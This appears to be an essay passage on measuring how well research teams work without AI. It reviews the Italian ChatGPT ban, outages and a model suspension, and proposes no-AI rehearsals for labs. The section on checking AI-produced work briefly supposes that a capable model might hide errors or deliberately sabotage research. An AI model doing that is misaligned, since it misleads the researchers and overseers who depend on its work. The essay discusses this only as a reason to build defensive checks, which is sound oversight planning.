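Real interruptions test this reasoning, because people lose AI during their ordinary work without volunteering. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes such natural experiments as more realistic than trials, but says that researchers often lack detailed data on how workers perform individual tasks.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Two groups of researchers have compared developers in Italy with developers in other European countries, using public records from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If output fell by 5% in Italy and rose by 1% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban would be a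 fall of about 6%. The method assumes that, without the ban, output would have changed by the same amount in both places.

Within weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the ban had cut Italian developers' output by around 50% for two business days, after which output recovered. The figure covers only releases, the packaged versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Among developers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Their total activity on GitHub did not fall.

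The 50% figure is weak evidence even for releases. The paper's main results include sixteen estimates of the ban's effect, covering four outcomes, two groups of developers and two periods, and only this one was statistically significant. About one of the sixteen would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Developers can also delay a release for two days without writing any less code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first paper with an analysis of more than 36,000 developers, comparing the four working days before Good Friday with four working days in the week before. On an average day, 23% of developers produced something. The ban raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to 2.1), which is no clear change in overall output. However, the share who closed an issue, such as a bug report,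 fell by about 0.45 points from an average of 1.4%, so the ban may have interfered with debugging.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after. For each of 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, it adds up the projects they created, the code changes they saved and the pull requests they opened. During the ban, this total was 6.4% lower in Italy than the comparison with the other two countries would predict, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 10%.

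The two papers' results differ most for inexperienced developers. Both papers identify these developers by how recently they joined GitHub. The table's first column gives Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 results, and the second gives those of Bonabi and colleagues.

| | First four working days | All four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Any output on a given day | Number of contributions |
| All developers | No clear change | 6.4% lower |
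| Newer accounts | About 8% higher | 15.2% lower |
| Older accounts | No clear change | No clear change |

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that inexperienced developers did better without ChatGPT because it had been giving them faulty answers that they were slow to detect. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that novices relied on it too much to keep up their pace alone. The largest weekly fall that Bonabi and colleagues found, 7.9%, came in the first week, so the length of the study period does not explain the disagreement. The choice of outcome does not seem to explain it either, since Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count contributions. The papers used different comparison countries and different cutoffs between newer and older accounts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

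It is therefore unclear whether the ban helped or harmed inexperienced developers. Both papers found little change in the total output of experienced developers, who are more like established researchers. This is mildly encouraging for an organization that might have to withdraw AI, but it would lose much more than the developers did under the ban.

Both estimates are averages over all developers in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of developers used it and the ban did not affect the rest, an overall fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 26% among users.

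Developers could also get around the ban with tools such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found in their first paper that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by about 52 points on a 100-point scale on the ban's first working day. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor was nearly 10% higher over the working week. These figures cover all internet users in Italy, so they don't show how many developers regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks.

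Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs did not distort their results, because they found similar effects in the first week of the ban alone, before many people would have started using one. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day of the ban, which weakens this argument. If many developers got around the ban, a complete loss of ChatGPT would have reduced output by more than 6.4%.

GitHub Copilot remained available throughout the ban. Bonabi and colleagues looked for signs that developers had switched to it by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not fully support. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They conclude that there was no substantial switching. Chance could easily explain the difference, but a smaller drop in the first group is also what one would expect if Copilot had softened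 the loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible too, while Bonabi and colleagues cite launch dates showing that neither had reached Europe yet.

ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time of the ban. Few developers can have lost skills or reorganized their work around it that quickly. An organization that had relied on AI agents for years would probably lose much more.

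The weekly estimates are too imprecise to show whether output recovered, although four weeks would be long enough to detect a quick recovery. Compared with the last week before the ban, output was lower by 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 percentage points, so the data fit a steady loss about as well as a partial recovery followed by another decline.

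Some of the results after the ban are hard to explain by access to ChatGPT alone. Novices had not fully recovered four weeks after regaining access, which Bonabi and colleagues interpret as a lasting disruption to the way they worked. Code reviews, issue reports and discussions rose to 9.6% above their level before the ban, although developers had ChatGPT in both periods. The researchers suggest that developers used some of the time ChatGPT saved them to help others. However, something else may have changed in Italy that spring but not in France or Portugal. If so, it could also account for part of the 6.4% fall.

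### Outages

Chatbot outages usually last hours, so people have no time to adapt, but they can often wait for the service to return. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study that found stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Trading fell more for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, which is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

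This suggests that some professionals stopped or delayed work when they lost ChatGPT. It does not show how well they could have worked without it, because an investor who expects the service back by the afternoon has little reason to read a long company report herself. Trading volume is also a poor measure of the quality of her decisions.

*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a preprint on the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024, analysed Reddit discussions and describes a mixture of emotional attachment to ChatGPT and practical reliance on it. The analysis covers people's reactions but doesn't measure their output, and people who were coping well had less reason to post. Together, the two studies are better evidence of people's dependence on ChatGPT than of what they could do without it.

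### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 interrupted the use of a much more capable tool, but users still had good substitutes. GitHub (2026) told Copilot users that Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days between its release and its suspension with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Claude Code can record which model helped with a pull request, so Hua could see when the first group switched models. Fable 5 appeared on 82% of that group's pull requests while it was available and on fewer than 1% during the suspension, when Opus 4.8 appeared on about 75%.

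The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned. Hua had no reliable comparison group for these daily counts, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

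Merge rates are a crude measure of that work. Before Fable 5 came out, the same developers already merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A developer who took three hours over a change instead of two, or accepted worse code, would have the same merge rate. The extra time should reduce her number of pull requests, unless she worked longer hours or chose easier tasks.

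Hua suggests that the older model could already do most of the tasks developers give to agents. That would fit with the 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot, which used one demanding task and compared Fable 5 with an even older model than the one most of Hua's developers fell back on. An organization that returned to a slightly older model might therefore lose little on routine work but much more on its hardest problems.

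During the suspension, the developers went back to the tools they had used a few days earlier. They had not had time to lose skills or build new projects around Fable 5, and they had no reason to distrust the work it had done. The result is useful to an organization that has to give up only its newest model, but it has almost no bearing on the effects of losing all its models.

### From a no-AI group to an organization

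Neither the Italian ban nor the Fable 5 suspension left a whole organization without AI for months, so they don't show how to convert a no-AI result into a forecast for such an organization. A rough calculation shows how much else the forecast would have to include. Suppose the team of ten has 70 essential analyses to complete. In a no-AI condition, each takes a researcher 10 hours, so with 350 hours a week the team would expect to finish in two weeks. But reviewing code and watching training runs by hand take another 5 hours per analysis, and checking the old work takes 900 hours. The total is 1,950 hours, or about five and a half weeks. If the team decides it can do without 20 analyses, the total falls to 1,650 hours, or a little under five weeks.

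Only the 10-hour figure comes from the experiment. The other numbers depend on how the organization uses AI and why it withdrew the tools. The 10-hour figure may also change during those weeks as people regain their old speed or grow tired.

A no-AI condition can support a narrower claim, for example that eight particular researchers averaged 10 hours on a certain kind of analysis in March while everyone around them still had AI. This is enough to plan a similar analysis in April if the researchers' habits and tools have not changed much. The estimate is less reliable for other staff, longer projects and later dates, and an organization planning for months without AI would need other evidence too.

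Failure is more decisive than success. If none of the eight researchers can complete the analysis without AI, even with plenty of time and a good reason to try, the organization should not count on them to do it in the first weeks after losing its AI tools.

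## How could a research organization test its ability to work without AI?

An organization can test its ability to work without AI by taking AI away from some staff for a few weeks and giving them essential work. METR had to persuade volunteers to give up AI, but an employer can choose both the tasks and the weeks, which removes much of the selection that undermined METR's second study. The employer mainly needs to know how many hours each task takes without AI, or what share of tasks are done to standard, and how much AI improves these results is secondary.

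### Essential work and acceptable results

Managers should start by listing the research that would have to continue if AI were withdrawn. An AI laboratory would probably have to keep testing the safety of models that customers are using, but it could postpone a study of a new training method. For each essential function, managers should then randomly select tasks from recent work, including tasks that AI agents did alone. If staff chose the tasks, they might leave out those they dread doing without AI, as developers in METR's study did. Sampling short and long tasks separately ensures that the sample includes some long ones, which are rare.

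Each function needs its own sample, because staff may have kept up some skills and not others. OpenAI estimates that between August and October 2026 its agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If staff hand over the work that agents do best, their ability to do analysis unaided may decline sooner than their ability to build infrastructure, though these rates do not measure how much of each kind of work people still do themselves.

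Managers should also decide in advance what result would be acceptable. If they wait until they have seen that analyses take 14 hours, they may be tempted to decide that 14 hours is fine. Suppose ten people have 350 working hours a week and must deliver 25 analyses. Each can take 14 hours in all, and if 2 of those go to review, the limit for the analysis itself is 12. The standards for a whole test might look like this:

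| Function | Task | Acceptable result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Analyse a new set of safety tests | Within 12 hours, with no error that changes the conclusion |
| Checking | Review AI-produced analyses, some with planted errors | At least 80% of the planted errors found, within 15 hours per analysis |
| Taking over | Change a program that agents wrote | Within 16 hours, and a reviewer accepts the change |
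| Monitoring | Watch a training run | Any failure noticed within an hour |

### Running the periods without AI

The organization should choose the no-AI weeks at random, even if it only wants to measure unaided capacity. Managers who picked the weeks themselves would probably pick quiet ones. Short notice helps too, since staff who know the date a month ahead can have agents write the scripts they will need.

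Removing AI from a whole team at once is better than removing it from each person on separate tasks, because nobody can then rely on a colleague's agent and the test includes the time people spend reviewing each other's work by hand. The team should keep the resources it would have in a real withdrawal, such as documentation and ordinary web search. The ban has to cover internal tools that call a language model. Blocking AI on the network, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial, is safer than relying on people's promises not to use it.

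Before staff learn which weeks will be without AI, they forecast how long each task would take without it. Managers can then use the forecasts to correct for differences in difficulty, and can check how accurate the forecasts are.

Graders should not know whether the author of a piece of work had AI, but this is hard to hide because AI-written code and prose often have a recognizable style. The organization can standardize the formatting and remove comments, then ask the graders to guess whether the author had AI. If they guess right much more often than half the time, their scores may reflect their opinion of AI. The graders should also work without the AI systems that the organization is preparing to distrust.

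Unfinished tasks must count as failures. Suppose staff attempt 20 analyses without AI. They finish 14 in 9 hours each and three in 15 hours each, and abandon the other three. The 17 completed analyses average about 10 hours, which is within the 12-hour limit, but only 70% of the 20 attempted met it. Capping each task at, say, 24 hours limits the staff time needed, as long as a task that reaches the cap also counts as a failure.

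To detect a loss of skill, the organization has to repeat the test. Staff would remember the old tasks, and newly written ones might be harder, so the organization can gather twice as many tasks as the first round needs and split them at random. Staff do one half in January, and the organization locks away the other half until December, along with the data and software those tasks require. Graders might become stricter in the meantime, so in December they should also regrade some of January's work without knowing when it was done.

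Tasks held in reserve slowly go out of date as research methods change, so each round should also include some new ones. The old tasks show whether staff have become slower, and the new tasks show whether they can do the organization's current research.

### Checking and taking over AI-produced work

A test that includes only new work would miss much of what staff face after an organization withdraws its AI agents. TechRadar reports that assignments OpenAI's agents seem to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Staff will inherit such assignments and have to correct them without the agents' help.

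Colleagues can test how well a researcher checks AI-produced analyses by planting known errors in copies of them. Some copies should have no planted error, because otherwise the researcher could do well by flagging every copy. If five of ten copies contain an error, a researcher who flags all ten catches every error, but her colleagues then waste time looking for five that don't exist. A copy with no planted error may still contain a real one that nobody had noticed, so someone has to investigate each apparent false alarm before marking the researcher's answer wrong.

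Planted errors are probably easier to find than those a capable model might introduce. Real mistakes that were found only months after an agent made them are better test material, though the organization may have few of them. If the organization is worried about deliberate sabotage, it can ask its most skilled staff to hide errors that would favour a particular conclusion.

Taking over a project requires a different skill from checking one. To test this skill, an organization can give a researcher a project that agents built under someone else's supervision and have her make a specified change without asking that person. The organization measures the time until a reviewer accepts the change, including the hours the researcher spends working out how the project fits together. If the work stalls because nobody wrote down why the agents chose a method, the organization can fix this by keeping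 better records.

### METR's alternatives

After its second study, METR listed several ways to continue measuring AI's effect on developers. Three of them don't require anyone to work without AI, so they can't measure the ability to work without it: analysing records of AI use, sending out questionnaires and testing what agents can do alone. The others could measure it, but each avoids one weakness by introducing another. METR's survey team later suggested a further option, shown in the table's last row.

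| Option | Weakness it reduces | Weakness it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments | Refusals and unfinished tasks | Says less about long periods without AI |
| Higher pay | Refusals and withheld tasks | Cost |
| Fixed tasks | Withheld tasks | Tasks are less like people's own work |
| Randomizing people | Withheld tasks, switching between conditions | More refusals, less precise results |
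| Removing AI for a month with some probability | Careless answers about AI's value, short exposure | A month of slower work for those who lose AI |

METR expects people to be more likely to comply with short, intensive experiments, especially for higher pay. Pay matters less for an employer, which can make the test part of the job. But staff can still deliberately work slowly, use AI secretly or resign, so a reluctant team may need some compensation.

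Giving everyone the same tasks stops people from withholding difficult work, but it also prevents them from using their knowledge of their own projects. In METR's first trial, that knowledge was one reason developers were fast without AI. Results from unfamiliar tasks may therefore underestimate how well staff would do on projects they know. Drawing tasks at random from a team's own work avoids both problems, although the tasks then differ in difficulty and the organization needs more of them.

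The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a cheap version with fixed tasks. Engineers would use each new AI model on about 50 tasks that take an hour each with its help, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per model. The time without AI would be an estimate, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. This saves money by not measuring how long the tasks take without AI, which is the measurement that matters most for a withdrawal. If the 50 tasks took 10 hours each by hand, doing them would take 500 hours and cost about $100,000 at the same hourly rate.

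An organization could carry out the survey team's proposal by asking people their price for giving up AI for a month and then making them random offers. Suppose one researcher asks for $1,000 and another for $8,000, and both are randomly offered $3,000. Only the first gives up AI, because the offer exceeds her price. Neither gains by naming a false price, because doing so could only make her miss an offer she wanted or have to accept one she didn't.

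People who would miss AI most usually keep it, so the no-AI group may look more capable than the staff as a whole. The organization could avoid this by adding a second lottery, in which a few people lose AI for a fixed payment regardless of the price they named. People don't know in advance which lottery will apply to them, so naming an honest price is still their best choice. METR would also ask employers for their price, since employers receive most of the benefit of AI at work.

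An organization that can assign work could sensibly draw tasks by lottery and remove AI from whole teams for two to four weeks. This largely solves the problem of withheld tasks and gives staff some time to adjust. It estimates uplift poorly because there are few teams to compare, but that is acceptable if the main aim is to measure hours without AI.

### How many tasks?

Becker and colleagues' trial gives an idea of how many tasks such a test would need. Their 95% confidence interval ran from tasks taking 2% longer with AI to 39% longer. On the logarithmic scale they used, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so

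standard error = (ln 1.39 − ln 1.02) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.079

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a 10% difference in time with 80% power, meaning that four out of five such trials would find a statistically significant result. The true difference must then be 1.96 standard errors from zero to reach the usual threshold, plus another 0.84 so that chance pulls the estimate back below the threshold only one time in five:

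required standard error = ln 1.10 / (1.96 + 0.84) ≈ 0.034

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Becker and colleagues had 246, so the new trial needs

246 × (0.079 / 0.034)² ≈ 1,300 tasks

At METR's average of two hours per task, 1,300 tasks would take 2,600 hours. If each task were a 10-hour analysis, a team of ten with a combined 350 hours a week would need about 37 weeks, and few organizations would spend that long measuring a 10% difference.

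They don't have to, because a withdrawal plan is more likely to fail over a large loss of speed than a small one. The same interval implies that times in METR's trial had a standard deviation of about 0.62 on the log scale after correcting for forecasts. Roughly two-thirds of tasks therefore took between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as predicted. If an organization's tasks vary as much, comparing no-AI times in January and December would need the following numbers for 80% power:

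| Increase in unaided time | No-AI tasks in each round | Hours per round, at 10 hours a task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 660 | 6,600 |
| 20% | about 180 | 1,800 |
| 60% | about 27 | 270 |

The last row matches Team B in the earlier example, whose unaided time rose from 10 hours to 16. Ten people could do the first round in less than a week. With so few tasks, they could easily miss a 20% increase in unaided time, but they would probably notice a loss of skill as severe as Team B's.

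These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if each task provided independent information. Someone who is tired or out of practice will be slow on all her tasks that week. If each person does five tasks and the times for the same person's tasks have a correlation of 0.1, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.4, from 27 to 38. Times for longer research tasks may also vary more than those for METR's tasks did, which would increase the number again.

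A test against a fixed minimum success rate can sometimes be smaller. If staff complete all 20 analyses to standard, the 95% interval for their true success rate runs from 83% to 100%, so a manager who needs 80% can be fairly confident they meet it. If they complete 14, the interval runs from about 46% to 88%, and she can't be sure they would usually succeed.

The more AI speeds up a team's research, the more work the team gives up by doing a test without it. Suppose a team spends 270 hours doing 27 analyses without AI, at 10 hours each. If each analysis takes 8 hours with AI, the team could have done about 34 in that time, so it gives up about 7. If each takes only 2 hours with AI, the team could have done 135, so it gives up 108. METR notes that this loss may grow as AI improves.

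If AI makes people five times as fast, however, a trial needs only a handful of tasks to show that it helps. Finding out whether the work takes 10 hours or 12 without AI still requires as many tasks as it did when uplift was low, and each task done without AI now takes up time in which people could have done more work with it.

### Manual flying as a precedent

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because pilots must be able to take over when automation fails. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert about the loss of manual flying skills. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2013), the alert recommended that pilots fly by hand when their workload was low, including while cruising outside airspace where aircraft fly at closely spaced altitudes.

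The FAA issued another alert in May 2017. It encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, with crews judging when it was safe (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). The FAA also wanted pilots to know when automation was the better choice, such as when they were busy or had to fly very precisely (AVweb, *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*).

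FAA (2022) leaves much to the pilot's judgement. It advises against blanket rules such as never flying manually at night, and against quotas such as 10 hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. A research organization that required one day a week without AI would also be setting a quota without evidence, since nobody has shown how much practice researchers need. It could compare teams that practise for different amounts of time, though it would need many teams to get a clear answer.

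ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, recommended that operators keep instructors and evaluators, not only pilots, proficient in manual flying. Research organizations can easily overlook the need to do the same for their own graders. Senior staff who grade unaided work may miss errors if they have relied on AI for years.

Pilots do little manual flying despite official encouragement. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew manually for an average of less than 5 minutes per flight. Without comparable figures from before the FAA's alerts, we can't tell whether the alerts made any difference. But the low figure suggests that an organization should record how much its staff practise instead of assuming that they follow its advice.

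Practice can also be a poor test of skill. Pilots who hand-fly on quiet days choose the easiest conditions, so logs of those flights would be little help in predicting how they would handle an emergency. Casner and colleagues found the gaps in their pilots' navigation skills by making equipment fail in a simulator. A research organization could similarly have staff tackle a hard problem without AI in a copy of a past project, which would not endanger current work.

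The comparison with pilots is limited because pilots train for a fairly stable set of manoeuvres, while researchers keep taking up new methods. Automation has also helped make flying safer overall. RASG-PA cites Airbus data showing fewer fatal accidents with newer generations of aircraft. Manual practice is useful for the rare occasions when automation fails, and no-AI rehearsals are useful for a similar reason.

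### Do rehearsals waste research time?

No AI laboratory appears to have published a rehearsal of working without AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes at length the list of evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic. The list includes staff surveys, about 15 interviews, counts of code and benchmark scores, but no test of staff working without AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so it may have run such a test privately. For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their agents, but the report does not describe taking the agents away.

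The closest public examples of such a test are days without AI. The website No AI Fridays, whose author writes as chief executive of the web-programming project htmx, urges software teams to turn off their AI assistants once a week. The site describes no measurements and approves of AI tools that review handwritten code, so teams would be practicing with some AI help rather than testing how well they work without it. Лубнина reports in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* that partners at Boston Consulting Group also recommend days without AI, comparing them to school tests without a calculator.

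One reason organizations don't rehearse working without AI may be that it looks like a waste of scarce research time. If a laboratory's staff believe AI makes them several times as fast, they would expect to lose most of a month's work by going a month without it. The laboratory would also fall behind competitors that kept using AI. This objection is strong for a full rehearsal by the whole organization.

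It is much weaker for a small sample. In the example, 27 analyses take 270 hours without AI, or about 1.6% of the 16,800 hours that ten people work in 48 weeks. The organization needed the analyses anyway, so the test adds only the extra time they take without AI. That is 216 hours if each analysis would have taken 2 hours with AI, and 54 hours if each would have taken 8.

Working without AI also saves money. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, so 270 hours without them would save about $81,000. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and the agents would have produced something for the money. Still, an estimate of a rehearsal's cost should subtract this saving.

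A tabletop exercise would take even less effort. METR's *Notes* lists one in which researchers spent two hours pretending to have much more capable AI than they did. An organization could do the reverse and have each team go through a normal week on paper, marking every step that would stop without AI. This would identify forgotten dependencies on AI, but it would not show how long the work takes by hand.

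An organization with limited time should probably begin with the tabletop exercise, then give each person a few randomly drawn no-AI tasks over the year. These tasks can reveal a large loss of skill long before a crisis, but not how a team copes when everyone loses AI at once. To test that, the organization should also take AI away from one essential team for two weeks each year. If the team fails to meet its standard, managers can retrain its staff or rely less on AI in that area while they still trust the systems enough to keep the rest of the research going.
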